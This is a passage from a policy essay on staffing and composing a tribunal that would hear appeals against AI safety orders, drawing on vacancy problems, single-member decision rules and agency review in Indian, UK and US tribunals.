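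If all three terms end on the same day and the replacements all arrive nine months later, the panel can sit 84 per cent of the time. That is better than 60 per cent, but the tribunal then has no members for nine months. Alternates appointed on the same day as the others would leave with them, so the figure would stay at 84 per cent instead of rising to 93.

The mine safety commission lost its quorum on August 30, 2018, when two commissioners' terms expired and left only two of the three members the law required, according to The National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018).

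Staggering the terms makes matters worse if the panel needs every seat filled. If the three terms end 19 months apart, so that no two vacancies overlap, the panel is one member short for 27 months out of every 57 and can sit only 53 per cent of the time. Staggering helps when the law also provides alternates or lets a panel sit with one member missing. The panel can then keep sitting through each vacancy, as long as an alternate's term does not end at the same time as the regular member's.

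### Four tribunals that stopped

India's Cyber Appellate Tribunal stopped working because of a single vacancy, the post of chairperson. The government set it up in 2006 to hear appeals in cases such as online fraud. According to itlaw.in, the statute gave it a chairperson and as many other members as the government chose to appoint. The chairperson retired in June 2011. Five years later the government had still not found a successor, and the IT ministry told Parliament that it could not say when one would be found.

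The Wire reports that while the post of chairperson was vacant, the tribunal met about twice a month, looked at the pending cases and adjourned them. In November 2016 the registrar postponed an appeal by the phone company Vodafone because no bench could assemble without the chairperson. Government auditors found that the tribunal had spent 276 million rupees in five years without deciding any appeals, and 66 were pending in March 2016. The government merged the cyber tribunal into TDSAT, India's telecommunications tribunal, in May 2017, almost six years after the post became vacant (TDSAT, 2017).

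India's Intellectual Property Appellate Board, which heard appeals over patents and trade marks, had no chair from May 2016 until January 2018 and no technical member for patents for even longer. In *Mylan Laboratories v Union of India* (2019), the Delhi High Court recorded 3,935 pending cases, 617 of them about patents, and let the chair hear urgent patent cases with the technical member for plant varieties. This allowed those cases to proceed, but it meant a plant specialist might have to help decide a dispute about a drug.

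The Indian government abolished the Board in 2021. According to a ruling by the Supreme Court of India (2025), the 2021 legislation transferred the work of several specialist appeal bodies to High Courts and commercial courts. The parties then had judges who could hear their cases but were no longer guaranteed a technical member.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has three members and needs two of them to decide a case. It lost its quorum in January 2017 and did not regain it until March 2022, when about 3,800 appeals were waiting. The law allowed the one remaining member to stay for a year after his term ended, but he could not decide cases alone. After he left in early 2019, the Board had no members for three years.

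The US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals over workplace safety citations, has three seats and needs two members to decide. By March 2025 it had gone nearly two years without a quorum, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Its only commissioner retired the next month, and Bloomberg Law's *Sole Safety Review Commissioner Retires, Halting Panel Functions* (2025) reported at least 32 stranded cases. The Senate confirmed one new commissioner that October, leaving the commission one short of a quorum.

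A person contesting a citation before OSHRC can be worse off with one commissioner than with none. According to Mondaq, an administrative law judge decides each case first, and any commissioner can then call it up for review within 30 days. If nobody does, the judge's decision becomes final and the losing side can go to a federal appeals court. New cases can therefore reach the courts when the commission is empty, but a lone commissioner can call up a case without having the power to decide it. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases pending and none closed that month.

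An AI tribunal with reserved seats could fail as either Indian body did, even with most of its members in office. The two American bodies had simpler quorum rules and a supply of eligible lawyers, but still stopped for years because nobody filled the posts.

### The Indian ruling of November 2025

India's years-long dispute over who controls tribunal appointments shows how hard it is to fix vacancies through legislation. On November 19, 2025, the Supreme Court struck down parts of the Tribunals Reforms Act of 2021. The Act set a minimum age of 50 for members, limited their terms to four years and required a selection committee to give the government two names for each vacancy. The court had rejected the same rules in an earlier case, and it held that Parliament had reenacted them without correcting their defects.

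The court was mainly concerned with the tribunals' independence, but two of these rules also affect vacancies. Shorter terms create vacancies more often. If each replacement takes nine months, three named seats are all filled at once 60 per cent of the time with four-year terms and 66 per cent with five-year terms. The minimum age reduces the number of eligible candidates, and in AI it would probably exclude most of the people who test models for a living.

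The court gave the government four months to set up an independent National Tribunals Commission, but the government missed the deadline. Hindustan Times' *Centre tells SC fresh tribunal reforms Bill likely in Monsoon Session* (2026) reports that the government instead warned the court that about 21 members were due to retire and that several benches could stop working. In March 2026 the court let retiring members stay until September 8, unless they reached the age limit first.

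The Indian government introduced a bill on August 10, and it became law three days later. The Gazette of India's *Tribunals Reforms Act, 2026* (2026) prints the text as introduced. The Commission runs selection through committees, which recommend one person for each vacancy and put one more on a waiting list. The government must appoint the recommended person within three months of receiving the recommendation. Members serve five years or until they reach an age limit.

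The three-month limit has two gaps. It starts when the government receives a name, so it doesn't limit how long the selection committee takes. If the committee took six months and the government took the full three, the post would be vacant for nine months, as in the example above. The section on appointments also does not say who fills the post if the government misses its deadline.

Supreme Court Observer's *New tribunal law raises more questions than answers* (2026) points out that the Commission has no responsibility for the tribunals' premises or staff, so the tribunals still partly depend on ministries that are often the main litigants before them. A lawyer quoted by Business Standard feared that the Commission would add "another layer of judicial and administrative red tape".

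The Act did not end the emergency measures. Saxena's *Centre To Supreme Court* (2026) reports that on September 8 the government told the court it was extending the terms of 248 members who had not yet served five years. The same day, the court kept three members of the National Green Tribunal in office, although it acknowledged in an order quoted in The Pioneer's *Tenure of 248 members of tribunals extended under new law* (2026) that they might be too old to qualify for an extension.

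A week later, lawyers' associations told the court that retirements were disrupting other tribunals, and the judges suggested a similar arrangement for those tribunals. According to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre’s stand on 1-mnth extension for Tribunals members* (2026), the attorney general objected that temporary extensions hinder new appointments. He had a point, since a government has less reason to hurry while the old members are still working, but without the extensions the Green Tribunal would have lost three members in one day.

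### Who pays for the delay

When no panel can sit, the order under appeal can stand, pause or lapse. If it stands, the developer must keep obeying it. If it pauses, it has no effect until a panel rules, and takes effect again if the panel upholds it. If it lapses, the regulator has to start again or drop the case.

The American examples show that delay can harm either the person appealing or other people. A federal employee who appealed against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board generally stayed out of the job while the case was pending. At the workplace safety commission, delay instead harms the workers whom the safety rules protect. Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) found that companies did not have to pay fines or make safety changes while their cases were pending. The delay in fines does little harm, but workers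 remain exposed to a hazard until the company fixes it.

An AI law could suspend a fine on a developer until the panel can hear the appeal, but keep a restriction on a dangerous model in force. An applicant refused a licence would normally have to wait without one, since it had none to begin with. But if nobody can hear its appeal for a year, the refusal becomes a ban without review. *Freedman v. Maryland* condemned this kind of delay in film censorship.

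The default also affects how quickly the government fills the seats. A government that wants a model off the market gains from an empty seat if orders stand, while a government friendly to the developer can gain if orders pause or lapse, because no official has to sign a decision lifting the order. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president may also be able to create the vacancy by dismissing a member. The safest default is therefore that the order should stand for a short, fixed period while another body hears the case, so that neither side gains from an empty seat.

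### The FRONTIER Act's clock

The FRONTIER Act as introduced avoids the problem because it has no panel to assemble. The Secretary of Commerce, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, hears the developer's challenge, which makes the hearing less independent. The table shows what would happen if Congress kept the bill's timetable but gave the hearing to an independent panel with reserved technical seats, and the developer applied on the last possible day.

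| Day | Panel can sit | Panel cannot sit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order takes effect | Provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Developer applies for a hearing | Developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the panel's decision | No decision |
| Before 45 | Secretary can issue a final order | Secretary cannot issue a final order |
| 45 | Any provisional order still in force lapses | Provisional order lapses and the restrictions end |

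The order in the last column ends because of the combined effect of three rules in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. A provisional order cannot last more than 45 days. The Secretary can issue a final order only if the developer did not apply for a hearing in time or its application has been decided. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against similar conduct unless the facts are materially different.

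The developer can therefore escape the restrictions by applying to a panel that cannot sit. If it did not apply, the Secretary could issue a final order once the 10 days had passed. The application blocks that order, and the restrictions end on day 45 without anyone deciding whether the model is dangerous. No other federal official could restrict the model on the same ground.

The government would have little chance of filling the seat in time. If a developer applies on day 10, 35 days remain before the order lapses. A nine-month vacancy lasts about 274 days, so the chance that it ends within 35 days of a random moment is only about one in eight. Even then, the new member might arrive too late to hear the case.

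Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary issue a final order whenever no panel can sit. But an administration could then keep a model off the market without a panel hearing by never filling the seat, because the panel hears only provisional orders and the Secretary can keep renewing a final order on new findings. The developer would have only the bill's narrow court review.

A better rule would extend the provisional order once and send the case somewhere else. For example:

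*If no valid panel can sit within five days of an application, the president of the tribunal shall certify this. The provisional order then continues until day 75 unless a court suspends it. The federal district court in Washington shall decide the application afresh by day 65, with the help of an expert whom the court appoints and both sides can question.*

This would leave the government 10 days to issue a final order if it won, as long as the bill also treated the court's ruling as the decision on the application. The developer would face up to 30 extra days of restrictions, but it would get an independent ruling. The government would gain little from leaving the seat empty, because it would have to defend the order before a judge who owed it no deference.

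### Remedies compared

The table compares the main ways to keep a panel working. It assumes three named seats, four-year terms and nine-month vacancies, except where a remedy changes them. Every row except the one on staggered terms also assumes that vacancies occur independently of each other.

| Remedy | Share of time a panel can sit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 per cent | Two appeals in five find no panel |
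| One alternate for each seat | 93 per cent | Uses up scarce specialists |
| Staggered terms alone | 53 per cent | Vacancies never overlap, so the stoppages add up |
| Members stay until replaced, if one departure in five is sudden | 91 per cent | Weakens members' independence |
| Appointment within three months | 83 per cent | Needs a fallback if the government is late |
| Borrowing one member for each seat | Up to 93 per cent | Few tribunals have AI specialists to lend |
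| Quorum of the lawyer and one of two technical members | 82 per cent | Allows tied votes and may leave out a needed field |
| Alternates and appointment within three months | 99 per cent | Combines the costs of both |

Alternates are the best single remedy for missing members, but they come from the same small supply of people as regular members. If only about four specialists in a field are eligible and free of conflicts, appointing one as a member and another as an alternate uses up half of them. Paying alternates by the day keeps the cost down.

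Letting members stay until they are replaced costs almost nothing and removes every gap caused by a term ending on schedule. It does not help when a member dies, resigns suddenly or leaves at once for another job. It also lets the government replace a member whose term has expired at any time, so it could keep one it likes for years and replace another as soon as a ruling displeased it. Limiting the extension to nine months or a year would reduce this danger. India's 2026 Act applies a stricter version to the Commission itself: a member who resigns normally stays for up to three months or until a successor arrives.

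**Deadlines with a fallback appointer.** An appointment deadline needs a consequence for missing it. For example, if the minister left a seat vacant for 90 days, the power to appoint could pass to the chief justice, who would choose from a waiting list that independent assessors had already approved. In the United States, a court could be the fallback appointer only for members who are inferior officers, because principal officers need the Senate's approval.

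The government can also start recruiting earlier. It knows when each term will end, so it can advertise the post nine months ahead and have a successor ready. The Indian lawyer Aishwarya Kaushiq, quoted in Business Standard, thinks the real reform would be to ensure that governments anticipate vacancies instead of reacting to them. Kaushiq also wants public data on how long each post stays empty. Such data would at least embarrass a government that left posts on an AI tribunal unfilled.

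A rule that passes the chair's duties to another qualified member is simple to include but easily forgotten. Under India's 2026 Act, the senior judicial member of the Commission acts as chairperson whenever that post is vacant. The Cyber Appellate Tribunal had a judicial member from April 2015, so a similar rule might have let it hear appeals for its last two years.

An AI tribunal could agree in advance to borrow members from other bodies, such as a virologist from a tribunal that hears appeals over medicines. This would work best for biology and cybersecurity, where other bodies have similar experts, and badly for loss of control, because hardly any other tribunal needs such a specialist. Borrowed members also have their own cases to finish, so the agreement should set out which tribunal's cases take priority during a 30-day appeal.

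An AI tribunal could copy the quorum rule of the US nuclear boards, which lets two members decide a case, normally a lawyer as chair and one technical member. It would then need a rule for disagreements between the two. If the chair had a casting vote, the lawyer could overrule the only scientist on a technical question. The tribunal could instead leave the order under appeal in place for two weeks while an alternate read the record and cast the deciding vote.

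The missing member's expertise is harder to replace. If the biologist's seat is empty, the lawyer and the model evaluation specialist could still decide whether the testers had asked enough questions, but not whether the answers would help someone grow a virus. The reduced panel could call an assessor on that point, as the sample rule provides when a technical member from another field has to sit.

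Legislators should be wary of a clause that makes the tribunal's acts valid despite any vacancy. India's 2026 Act has one for its Commission, where it does little harm because the Commission mostly runs selections. But if a tribunal reserves seats for technical members, a court might read the clause as allowing a panel without any. That would keep the tribunal running but defeat the purpose of reserving the seats. Letting one member decide alone could have the same effect.

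## Decisions by one member

Letting one member decide an appeal removes most of the quorum problem, because a tribunal can sit as long as one suitable member is available. It also saves fees and makes hearings easier to schedule. Tribunals in several countries have moved toward single-member decisions, and that member is nearly always a lawyer.

### Why the lawyer stays

The UK's First-tier Tribunal hears appeals on subjects from disability benefits to tax, and its judges often sit with doctors, accountants, surveyors or other non-legal members. The Ministry of Justice's *Composition of First-tier Tribunal and Upper Tribunal panels* (2018) estimated that these members worked about 95,000 days a year for about £30 million in fees, or about £315 a day. Halving those days would save about £15 million a year. The ministry assumed that a judge would always remain on the panel, so all the savings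 came from the other members.

Keeping the judge has practical advantages. Someone has to run the hearing and write a decision that will survive a further appeal, which is often limited to legal errors. Leaving out a specialist who is paid by the day also saves money, while leaving out a salaried judge does not. Sometimes legislation decides who sits, and the Cayman bill lets only a lawyer sit alone.

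A member who decides alone need not be a lawyer. In the First-tier Tribunal's Property Chamber, some surveyors can chair hearings and decide cases alone. The Senior President of Tribunals' consultation *Panel Composition in the First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber)* (August 2026) proposes letting senior surveyors also handle applications that follow a decision, starting with rent cases, which are mostly about valuation. New housing laws are expected to raise the chamber's residential caseload from about 12,500 cases a year to at least 36,000. An AI tribunal could likewise let a technical member alone decide a narrow question about testing, with a staff lawyer available to help.

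Having one member decide appeals would save an AI tribunal little money. The 30 days that two technical members spent on each appeal in the earlier example would cost about £9,500 at the UK's average fee, or about $40,000 at the full US cost. Either sum is much less than the cost of wrongly blocking a leading model or wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Reducing delay and coping with vacancies are better reasons for single-member sittings.

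### The UK's shift to judges sitting alone

Until 2018, the Senior President of Tribunals, the judge who leads the UK's main tribunals, had to consider the panels each tribunal had used before it joined the unified system. In 2016 the government proposed making one member the default, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Transforming our justice system*. The rules now set no default. The Senior President must decide whether one, two or three members hear each type of case, and consult the Lord Chancellor before changing the arrangements.

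A pilot planned to last six months began on November 1, 2019, in the General Regulatory Chamber, which hears appeals against regulators. It allowed a judge to sit alone in three kinds of data protection case: appeals against penalty notices, requests for an order to move a complaint forward, and requests to refer an offence to a higher tribunal. The Senior President later made the arrangement permanent. The chamber argued that such cases do not draw on the non-legal members' specialisms, but it did not rely on evidence that judges in the pilot had decided as well as panels.

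During the pandemic, a broader direction let a salaried judge send a case to a judge alone, or to a smaller panel, if it could not otherwise proceed or would face unacceptable delay. The direction took effect on March 18, 2020 and expired on September 18, 2021. An AI tribunal should be careful about copying it, even with an expiry date, because the exception could cover two appeals in five in a tribunal with three named seats and no alternates.

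After a second consultation in 2022, the Senior President of Tribunals' *Panel composition in the First-tier Tribunal*, published in May 2023, adopted most of the proposals. The table shows the main results.

| Chamber | Matters a judge can decide alone | Matters that keep a panel |
|---|---|---|
| General Regulatory | Agreed withdrawals, preliminary issues and, where the chamber's president thinks it suitable, appeals against enforcement notices and penalties | Disputes that require weighing the public interest in releasing information |
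| War Pensions and Armed Forces Compensation | Preliminary issues, such as whether a claim was too late | Final decisions after a hearing |
| Social Entitlement | Some disability benefit appeals that involve no assessment of the claimant's abilities; eligibility for criminal injuries compensation | Assessments of a claimant's abilities |
| Property | Land registration; questions of law in farming and drainage cases | No change for cases about valuation or amounts |
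| Health, Education and Social Care | None of the proposed mental health cases | Reviews of whether a hospital can keep detaining a patient |

The new rule on enforcement notices is the most relevant to AI, because a company's appeal against an order from the data protection regulator is among the nearest UK equivalents of an appeal against a safety decision. The chamber thought these appeals suitable for a judge alone because they did not involve the other members' specialisms. That may be true of most data cases, but an appeal over an AI system could depend on whether an attacker can extract people's personal details from the model, and a judge would need help with that.

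### The arguments in the UK consultation

Some members of the General Regulatory Chamber argued that it is not always clear in advance which specialism will be useful. The Senior President of Tribunals called this too speculative a reason to keep full panels, and noted that the objectors had not identified specific issues that a judge alone could not decide. That is a fair answer for a tribunal that has decided thousands of similar cases. A new AI tribunal would have no such record, so predicting which cases are simple would be harder.

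A similar dispute arose over disability claimants who lose a benefit because they miss an assessment. Objectors said the claimant's condition might explain the absence, and a doctor could help judge the excuse. The Senior President replied that judges already decide such questions alone for other benefits. If an AI developer missed a deadline for handing over test records and claimed it could not extract them from its systems, a lawyer could not easily tell whether that was true.

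Some respondents thought panels give decisions more credibility with the public, but the Senior President refused to shape panels according to public perception. The TUC (2023), which represents UK trade unions, made the case for non-legal members in employment tribunals. It cited 2011 research by Corby, who found that they contributed mainly through their knowledge of workplaces. Having judges decide alone would also reduce diversity, because people from ethnic minorities make up 18 per cent of non-legal members but 12 per cent of tribunal judges. The Senior President considered this reduction proportionate to the gain in efficiency.

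The Senior President did not adopt the proposal for mental health cases, which would have let a judge decide alone, on paper, whether a hospital could keep detaining an adult patient who did not want to attend or be represented. Respondents pointed out that the only evidence would come from a clinician who believed in the detention, and that a medical member could test it better than a judge alone. Clinicians might also take less care over their reports if they expected no questions. The Senior President found the issue finely balanced but chose caution because the cases concern personal liberty, while accepting that a judge alone could justly decide most of them.

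This reasoning fits AI appeals well. If a small developer cannot afford its own experts, the regulator's test report may be the only technical evidence in the file, and a technical member may be the only person able to question it. A technical member may also be the only person able to question a developer's claim that its patch works, if the regulator has few engineers and does not contest the claim.

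### What the UK's success rates show

The Ministry of Justice offered examples to show that smaller panels do little harm. Deportation appeals succeeded in 32 to 38 per cent of cases each year from 2012 to 2017, although non-legal members stopped sitting routinely in June 2014. Unfair dismissal claims succeeded at about 10 per cent of hearings in the late 2000s and at 7 to 11 per cent after judges began to hear them alone in 2012.

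Steady success rates suggest that judges sitting alone did not become much harsher or more lenient. The rates do not show that the judges were equally accurate, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 30 of every 100 models are dangerous, a panel that blocks exactly those 30 has the same success rate as a judge who blocks 20 of them and 10 safe ones.

From October 2014 to April 2015, the tribunal for special educational needs cut its normal panel from three members to two, which saved about £76,000 in fees. In 322 appeals, parents or their representatives asked for a third member twice and got one once. Judges asked 32 times, or in about 10 per cent of appeals, and always got one. The ministry took the small number of requests from parents as a sign that they were content, but parents may not have known, as judges did, that they could ask or what a third member would add.

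### Sixty-six panels and one appeal

Thomas and Genn (2013), in *Understanding tribunal decision-making*, gave the same appeal to 66 UK tribunal panels on ordinary working days. Each panel had a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. The appeal was a real case in which a mother had claimed a disability benefit for her 10-year-old son, who had ADHD, and the government had refused it. The researchers chose this case because the evidence was finely balanced. Some panels had only the original papers, some also watched a film of the hearing, and some had the papers with the extra information from the hearing added in writing. Members recorded their own views when they first read the file and again at each later stage.

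Fifty-two per cent of the panels rejected the appeal. The judges, doctors and disability members did not differ significantly in their first or final views. The amount of information mattered much more. Twenty-four per cent of panels with only the original papers allowed the appeal, compared with 60 per cent of those that saw the hearing and 50 per cent of those that had the same information in writing.

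Discussion changed some members' minds, so the similarity between types of member is weaker support for letting the judge decide alone than it first appears. Between their first and final views, 22 per cent of members switched sides, including 26 per cent of the judges and 18 per cent of the doctors. Thirty-nine per cent said they would or might have decided differently without the panel. At least 80 per cent said they had relied moderately or heavily on each colleague's expertise.

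Some of those switches came from watching the hearing. In the two groups that worked only from papers, 12 and 18 per cent switched. These figures are a better estimate of the effect of talking to colleagues, because discussion was the main thing that could change a view there.

The study has clear limits as evidence about technical cases. It used one case with no known right answer, so it cannot show whether the switches were improvements. No judge decided alone, so the panels cannot be compared with single judges. The file contained no official medical evidence, which gave the doctor little to interpret. The members disagreed most over a school report saying that the boy had no problems there, which a judge can read as well as a doctor can. An AI appeal would depend on test records, on which a lawyer's and an engineer's first views might differ much more.

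### The US immigration board

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice, hears appeals against immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders. Its members are all lawyers, so its experience shows the effect of assigning fewer members to a case, but not the effect of losing a technical member.

According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), a 1999 rule let one member uphold a decision without giving reasons if the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issue was either settled by precedent or too minor for a panel. An official evaluation found that the pilot was a success but that it was too early to judge its effect on the quality of decisions, according to the court in *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government still expanded the scheme, making single-member decisions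 the main method for routine cases and reserving three-member panels for a short list of others, such as those of major national importance, according to a Department of Justice fact sheet (2002).

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the backlog of pending appeals fell from nearly 59,000 in the 2000 financial year to under 27,000 in 2006. The average time to decide an asylum appeal fell from about 1,100 days to about 400.

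The share of decisions in favour of asylum seekers also fell, from 21 per cent before the March 2002 change to 10 per cent in the four and a half years after it. Giza (2020), in *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration*, reports that from 2004 to 2006 immigrants won 7 per cent of appeals decided by one member and 52 per cent of those decided by three.

Giza's comparison exaggerates the effect of panel size, because the board did not assign cases at random. AILA's (2002) comments on the proposal list the cases reserved for panels, including those in which an immigration judge had plainly misapplied the law or made a clear factual error. Many of the strongest appeals therefore went to panels.

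GAO's comparison avoids this problem because it covers all asylum appeals before and after the change. But in the same period the government cut the board from 23 authorised members to 11, and the members it kept may have differed from those who left. They also decided many more cases and often gave no reasons. The reform as a whole coincided with far fewer successful appeals, but GAO's figures cannot separate the effect of having one member decide from the effects of haste or changes in membership.

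Reentry Net's *Research and Policy Library* summarises a study for the American Bar Association, which found that the share of board decisions appealed to the federal courts rose from 5 per cent in 2001 to 15 per cent in 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that the extra cases were creating a new backlog in those courts. The Department of Justice responded that the courts still upheld more than 90 per cent of the board's decisions, about the same share as before.

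Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose the courts overturn one in ten of the board's decisions that they review. If 5 per cent of its decisions reach the courts, they overturn 5 in every 1,000 that the board makes. If 15 per cent do, they overturn 15. The number of mistakes found triples, even though the courts still overturn one in ten of the decisions they review. Some of the extra mistakes might have existed before, without anyone appealing against them.

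Later figures cast doubt on the time saved by using one member. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) cites a 2012 finding by the department's inspector general. The review office had reported an average of 54 days for one member and 76 for three, but it counted from different starting points. Over the whole appeal, the average was 372 days with one member and 361 with three. Most of that time went on stages that using one member does not shorten.

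AILA also argued that single-member review makes it hard for the board to notice its members' errors. A colleague on a panel can object or dissent, but when one member decides without giving reasons, nobody else on the board has to read the file.

The board had already moved in stages from three-member to one-member decisions, and the 2026 rule went further by making any review on the merits discretionary. In March a federal district judge in the District of Columbia struck down parts of the rule in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) explains that this was mainly because the department had not consulted the public first. An AI tribunal under the same pressure would be safer with limits in its statute, which the government could not change by issuing a rule.

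### India's rule on single-member benches

India's National Green Tribunal shows how a statute can limit such changes. In December 2017, when the tribunal was short of members, the environment ministry amended the tribunal's procedural rules to let the chairperson form a bench of one in exceptional circumstances. Lawyers who appeared before the tribunal challenged the amendment. A bench of one cannot meet the 2010 Act's requirement for equal numbers of judicial and expert members. The Supreme Court suspended the amendment in January 2018.

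The ministry had a real problem, because some cases would wait unless one member could hear them alone. But an exception for vacancies would reward the government for leaving posts empty and let a judge decide a pollution case without a scientist on the bench. The objectors could argue that Parliament had fixed the bench's composition. UK objectors could not, because the law there leaves the size of most panels to the Senior President.

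### How votes add up

A three-member panel should be right more often than one member deciding alone if its members vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three would be right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 per cent, so the majority would be right about 78 per cent of the time.

The gain shrinks or disappears when one member knows much more than the others. Suppose that on a technical question two lawyers are each right 55 per cent of the time and a specialist 80 per cent. Both lawyers are right in about 30 per cent of cases. They split in another 49.5 per cent, and the specialist then decides correctly four times in five. The panel is right about 70 per cent of the time:

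0.55² + (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.80) ≈ 0.70

This panel is right more often than one lawyer but less often than the specialist alone. It would beat the specialist only if each lawyer were right more than two-thirds of the time.

The table adds a legal question, which the lawyers answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and the specialists 55 per cent. All these rates are invented.

| Who decides | Right on a technical question | Right on a legal question |
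|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 55 per cent | 80 per cent |
| One specialist | 80 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Two lawyers and one specialist | 70 per cent | 82 per cent |
| One lawyer and two specialists | 82 per cent | 70 per cent |

On these figures, one lawyer can handle a purely legal question almost as well as any panel, which supports letting a judge decide such matters alone. But leaving the technical question to the same lawyer lowers the success rate from 82 to 55 per cent.

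Most appeals against safety decisions raise both kinds of question. If a decision is correct only when both answers are correct, a lone lawyer decides correctly 44 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.55), and so does a lone specialist. Either mixed panel decides correctly about 57 per cent of the time if its members vote separately on each question. If the panel with two specialists lets its lawyer settle the legal question, the figure rises to about 65 per cent.

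Members who talk before they vote can do better than the arithmetic suggests, because they can learn who knows most about each question. In Thomas and Genn's study, 19 per cent of the panels that began with a split ended up siding with the original minority. If an outnumbered specialist persuaded two lawyers that often, whether or not the specialist was right, the panel's accuracy would rise only from 70 to about 72 per cent. If the lawyers always gave way, it would reach 80 per cent, but their votes would add nothing.

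Discussion can also make decisions worse. A confident member may talk the others out of a correct view, and adding members does not correct an error if they all trust the same flawed test report. However, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2009) published an argument that panels limit the effect of individual quirks in a way that a judge alone cannot. A judge who distrusts every developer can act on that distrust when sitting alone, but needs another member's vote on a panel.

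### Dividing the work

The earlier sample rule allows one member to deal with matters short of the final decision. The best test of which matters one member can decide is whether the parties dispute a technical fact that could affect the result. The table applies this test to an AI tribunal.

| Matter | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable, hearing dates and length of documents | Legal member | The panel can change them |
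| Late appeals and unpaid fees | Legal member | The panel takes over if the excuse is technical |
| Developer withdraws its appeal | Legal member | The safety decision stays in force |
| Both sides agree to new restrictions | Full panel | The panel checks that the new restrictions would work |
| Urgent temporary order | Legal member, after advice from a technical member on call | Ends after seven days unless the panel renews it |
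| Failure to hand over test records | Legal member | The panel takes over if the developer gives a technical reason |
| Whether the tests were sound or a patch works | Full panel | None |
| Final decision on the appeal | Full panel | Only the listed procedural exceptions |

Urgent temporary orders are the hardest decisions to assign to either one member or the full panel. A developer facing an order that takes effect within 90 minutes, as the Fable 5 letter did, needs someone who can act the same day, and one member can. But a temporary order can do lasting damage, because if one member lets a developer release a model's weights for a week, nobody can get the copies back. One member should therefore be able to narrow the order under appeal, or pause it for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but only the full panel should be able to allow a release of weights.

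The law should also specify who can sit alone. The UK statute on the Employment Appeal Tribunal, *Composition of Appeal Tribunal*, requires any regulations that allow a single member to sit alone to specify who that member can be. On an AI tribunal, the single member would normally be a lawyer. A technical member could sit alone to settle the practical details of something the panel has already decided in principle, such as how the testers should run agreed extra tasks.

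A party that wants the full panel needs a simple way to ask for it. The rule might read:

*When the tribunal assigns a matter to one member, it shall tell the parties the member's name. Within two days, a party may ask for the full panel. The president shall grant the request if the parties dispute a technical fact that could affect the result, and shall otherwise refuse it in writing, with reasons. A member who discovers such a dispute shall refer the matter to the panel without waiting for a request. A request does not suspend the safety decision or extend the deadline for deciding the appeal.*

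The president should decide requests to move a case from one member to a panel, because a member who has misunderstood the evidence may not see that the case is difficult. At the US immigration board, the member who first screened an appeal could decide it or send it to a panel, so one misjudgement could determine both whether a panel heard the appeal and how it was decided. If the president is hearing the case alone, a deputy should decide the request.

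The duty to refer matters at least as much as the right to ask for a panel, since judges in the special educational needs pilot asked for a third member 16 times as often as parents did. The last sentence of the rule discourages developers from asking for a panel just to gain time. A developer could still ask for one over every timetable, so the tribunal should be able to refuse such requests in one line.

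## What happens to technical findings after the panel decides

A panel's decision is rarely final, even when the panel is full and has the right specialists. The head of the agency may be able to review the decision, a court can review it after that, and either may send the case back. These later reviewers usually have less technical training than the panel, and they can discard its findings without showing them to be wrong.

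### Review by the head of the agency

The best-documented example is the US Patent and Trademark Office. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which would also issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. The Office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board has hundreds of judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. They sit in panels of at least three and decide whether challenged patents are valid. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only officials whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms could hold as much authority as these judges had (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

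The Supreme Court kept the board and let the Office's Director review its decisions. The Senate confirms the Director but not the board's judges. A dissent argued that the judges were perhaps lesser officials "to begin with" and that the Court should have left the system alone.

The ruling covered one type of patent case, but its reasoning would probably apply to an AI panel if the Secretary of Commerce appointed its members and its decisions bound the government. A Senate-confirmed official, whom the President could probably dismiss at will, would then need the power to review those decisions. Congress could avoid this by having the Senate confirm every panel member, but vacancies would last longer.

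*Arthrex* did not settle how closely the Director should review a panel's findings of fact. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Arthrex Decision, Interim USPTO Guidance Allows Straight-to-Director Review of Any Issue*, the Office's first procedure let the Director reconsider any question of fact or law without deferring to the panel. When the Office wrote a permanent rule, one commenter wanted the Director to overturn findings of fact only for clear error, and another wanted fresh review of everything. USPTO's *Rules Governing Director Review of Patent Trial and Appeal Board Decisions* (2024) set no standard of review, to keep the Director's options open. A commenter who feared that the Director's involvement would politicise patents suggested that the Office delegate these reviews almost entirely, but the Office rejected this too.

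Fresh review by a non-specialist can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a panel answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no technical questions correctly, the agency head answers 60 per cent correctly, and the head's view prevails whenever they differ. If their mistakes are independent, in 100 cases the head would correct 12 of the panel's 20 mistakes but overturn 32 of its 80 right answers, reducing the number of right answers from 80 to 60. A head with good advisers would do better, but *Arthrex* does not require the head to have any.

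### How the patent Director has used the power

Director John Squires issued his first review decision in October 2025. After a challenge by a company called InComm, three judges had found that a patent on selling lottery tickets online was invalid. Squires concluded that InComm's expert had made inconsistent statements and was unreliable. He ended the case without returning it to the panel, so the judges could not say whether the rest of the evidence supported their finding (Estes, Gardner and Jones, 2025, *Cut to Black(hawk)*).

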